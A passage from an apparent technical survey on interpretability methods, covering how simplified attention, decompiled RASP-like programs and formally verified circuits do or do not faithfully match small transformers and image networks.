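High match accuracy doesn't identify the right circuit either. For one InterpBench model, EAP-IG found 30 different circuits of 177 connections, with an average match accuracy of 100%. None of them can be the known circuit, which scored 97.8%. They may still contain the right mechanism, sharing the essential connections and differing only in the others. The known circuit originally had 14 connections, and Geng and colleagues added the other 163 because they had to include every outgoing connection of its components to reproduce how InterpBench runs it.

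### Simplified attention on unfamiliar brackets

An explanation can also be accurate on familiar inputs and fail on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using two-layer transformers trained on strings of balanced brackets (Dyck strings) with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. The first layer computes each position's nesting depth. The second uses this depth to attend to the most recent unmatched opening bracket, whose type determines the right closing bracket.

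They simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

- **Clustering** replaces each query and key vector with the nearest of a limited number of cluster centres.
- **Dimension reduction** keeps only the few directions that account for most of the variation in the queries and keys. The technique is called singular value decomposition, or SVD.
- **One-hot attention** is argmax applied to the attention weights.

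They fitted the clusters and directions to 1,000 training strings, while argmax needs no data. They then compared the simplified models with the originals on three kinds of string. Familiar strings repeated a pattern of opening and closing brackets from training but with different bracket types, and the other two kinds had new patterns or deeper nesting. The original models were perfect on familiar strings, nearly perfect on new patterns and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

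With only four dimensions, the SVD version matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of familiar strings. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original and was wrong. The clustered version showed a similar gap. A researcher who relied on either version would have wrongly predicted that the model could not handle new patterns.

The simplified vectors seem to keep coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lose finer distinctions. Knowing that the depth is odd is enough to find the right bracket in a string at most two deep, where it can only mean depth 1, but not in a string six deep, where it could mean 1, 3 or 5. Both the original and an eight-dimensional version made errors of this kind, attending to brackets two levels too high or too low. The eight-dimensional version also failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

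Argmax erred in the opposite direction. It was faithful on familiar strings and new patterns but slightly more accurate than the model on deeper strings. The model sometimes gives the right bracket the largest weight and still answers wrongly, because the other brackets together outweigh it. For example, if it puts 0.4 of its weight on the correct "[" and 0.35 and 0.25 on two round brackets, the blend favours ")", while argmax uses only the "[" and gives the correct "]".

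Like the finite-state machines of Omlin and Giles, the simplified version is better at the task than the original model and therefore less faithful to it. The small weights that argmax discards explain some of the model's errors.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the clusters and directions to a wider range of strings might narrow the gaps. Some gaps might remain, because a feature that accounts for little of the variation between vectors can still be essential on difficult inputs. A method that keeps the directions with the most variation would drop such a feature even if the data included it.

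### The same test on computer code

In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues trained larger models to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. They then applied SVD to one attention head at a time and counted how often the simplified model made the same prediction as the original, using only cases the original got right.

Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. It was no lower on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

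The gap was small for spaces and keywords, which depend mostly on nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. This head seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. An average over all characters would mostly hide the larger gaps, because many characters are easy to predict from nearby text.

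These results concern pruning more than binarization, because SVD drops directions but leaves the remaining values continuous. The test also considers only the model's correct predictions, so it cannot detect the opposite gap, where a simplified version corrects the model's mistakes.

### From transformers back to programs

Huang and colleagues looked for a RASP-like program inside an ordinarily trained transformer, which is the reverse of what Tracr does. They trained small models on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages with inputs of up to 50 tokens, then measured match accuracy on inputs of up to 150 tokens. A successful program therefore has to predict the model's output well beyond the input lengths the model was trained on.

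Since one wrong position makes the whole input count as a mismatch, the 90% standard is hard to meet on long inputs. If an input requires 100 predictions and errors are independent, a program needs about 99.9% accuracy on each prediction to meet the standard.

The method has three main steps:

1. Rewrite the transformer as an equivalent program, with a separate variable for each path that information can take. This works only if a fixed linear operation can stand in for layer normalization, which rescales each vector according to its own spread.
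2. Prune the program with learned masks, keeping its output distribution close to the model's. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent token in a text, this cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.
3. Replace the remaining learned tables and MLPs with simple primitives, such as "attend to the same token", wherever the program still matches the model.

The programs keep softmax attention throughout and are discrete only where this preserves the model's behaviour. The three-line program, for example, needs softmax because it averages all the tokens into a histogram and gives the highest logit to the token with the largest share. With argmax, the head would attend to only one token and could not count.

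The program for copying a text without repeated tokens is closer to discrete. One attention step records which token came before each position. Another finds the position whose preceding token matches the current one and copies the token at that position. Each step attends to a single position, so replacing softmax with argmax would probably cause few errors.

A program for brackets nested up to four deep combines graded and discrete parts. Even attention gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that starts every text. A threshold step then allows another opening bracket only if

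share of opening − share of closing < 4 × share of start markers

This rule works at any length because each text has exactly one start marker, and its share shrinks at the same rate as the others as the text gets longer. With two unclosed brackets, the program compares 0.10 with 0.20 in 20 tokens and 0.05 with 0.10 in 40 tokens. The bracket-counting circuit of Gao and colleagues failed on long lists because it compared a similar average with a fixed score.

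### Which models become programs

Huang and colleagues found programs mostly for models that also worked on inputs longer than those in training.

| Type of task | Tasks | Models that work on longer inputs | Programs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

The algorithmic successes include finding the most frequent token, sorting, counting, and copying texts in which no token or no pair of tokens repeats. The failures are copying texts with many repeats, adding binary numbers, and parity (telling whether the number of 1s is even or odd). On inputs of 101 to 150 tokens, the models for copying repetitive texts and for addition got nothing right, and the parity model got 63% right.

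The method can fail to produce a program even when the task is simple and the model performs it perfectly. One of the five unexplained languages consists of strings without three 0s in a row, which a four-state machine can recognize. The model was right on every test string, but the linear replacement for layer normalization changed its behaviour too much. The method also failed on brackets nested up to three deep, although it succeeded at depths of 2, 4 and 12. These failures depend on how a particular model does its task, and a different model for the same task might be easier to convert.

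Replacing learned parts with primitives did not reduce match accuracy on average. It was 93% after the first round of pruning, 95% just before the replacement and 95% after it. But the procedure almost guarantees this result, because the averages include only models that passed the 90% test, and a primitive replaced a learned part only if the match was preserved.

Primitives replaced only a minority of the learned parts: 34% of the steps that choose where to attend, 30% of those that turn variables into logits and 19% of the MLPs. For the tables in the remaining attention and logit steps, Huang and colleagues looked for versions with few nonzero entries and whole-number values. They interpreted the other MLPs by inspecting inputs and outputs. The replaced parts can therefore become simple rules without loss, but the figures don't measure how much faithfulness would be lost by simplifying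 every part.

An explanation can match a model on familiar inputs but not on longer ones. In another experiment, six models were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens and failed on longer inputs. When Huang and colleagues required a match only on the short inputs, they could decompile three of the six. The resulting programs did not match the models on longer inputs, so they could not explain why the models fail there. Huang and colleagues could not decompile the other three even on short inputs, where those models gave the right answer at least 99% of the time.

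The programs varied less than the circuits when Huang and colleagues trained ten models to find the most frequent token, each from a different random starting point. Pruning produced seven different circuits, but all ten models yielded the same program. The circuits can differ in which head does the counting, a detail the program leaves out. This suggests that some of the arbitrary variation between circuits is in where a model carries out an algorithm, not in which algorithm it uses.

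### Circuits with a proof

Testing on more inputs can never rule out a failure on an input that nobody tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit stays close to the model over a whole region of inputs. Their condition is

|circuit(x) − model(x)| ≤ δ for every x within distance ε of a sample input

Here δ is the largest tolerated difference between the network's output and the circuit's. A circuit can match the network on the sample input but not on nearby inputs. Suppose the network computes max(0, x) + 10·max(0, x − 1.05) and the sample input is 1. The second unit is off there, so a circuit without it gives the same output. At 1.1, the network outputs 1.6 and the circuit outputs 1.1. If the region includes 1.1 and δ is 0.1, a proof would fail and the search would keep the second unit.

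To obtain such proofs, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. Verification software computes a guaranteed bound on the difference between the two outputs. The search starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the condition still holds. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked the condition only on sample images.

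The networks are small image models, and the components are neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. The second column of numbers gives the share of sample-checked circuits that meet the condition throughout the region.

| Images | Size, checked on samples | Circuits that hold throughout the region | Size, proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
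| MNIST digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| Runway images | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

The proved circuits hold in 100% of cases by construction. They capture behaviour that the sample-checked circuits left out, using only about one to three more components. A circuit fails this test if it is wrong at even one point, so the 9.5% doesn't mean that the other circuits are wrong on most images. The proofs take between 3 and 50 minutes per circuit on average, compared with less than a second for sampling.

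Hadad and colleagues apply the same idea to the values that replace missing components. They keep the sample image fixed and let the replacement values range over everything the network could produce on nearby images. Depending on the dataset, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zero ablation stayed within the tolerance, as did 33% to 63% of those found with mean ablation. Neither method was consistently better. A circuit that looks faithful with one set of replacement values often fails with others that the network could produce.

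These guarantees cover small changes to familiar images, but not new kinds of input, such as a longer string or a different programming language. The circuits also keep continuous activations, so the proofs bound only the loss from pruning. Bounding the loss from rounding would require a similar proof for a circuit whose units apply step functions.

Even if an explanation matches a model on every possible input, the model may use a different mechanism. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the model's computation, and Hadad and colleagues give an example. Their network has six units and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. It combines the units with "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of units are 1.

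| Unit | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | x₂ |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ |
| 4 and 5 | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| 6 | x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0 |

Units 2 and 3 cancel, as do units 4 and 5, so the output is always x₂. Unit 1 alone gives the same output on every input. Units 2 and 4 together also give that output, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂. These two circuits share no units, yet both are completely faithful. A search that removes one unit at a time could also stop at units 1, 2 and 3, since removing any one of them changes the output, even though unit 1 alone would be enough.

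Flipping any one of the six units in the full network, including those that each circuit leaves out, flips the output.
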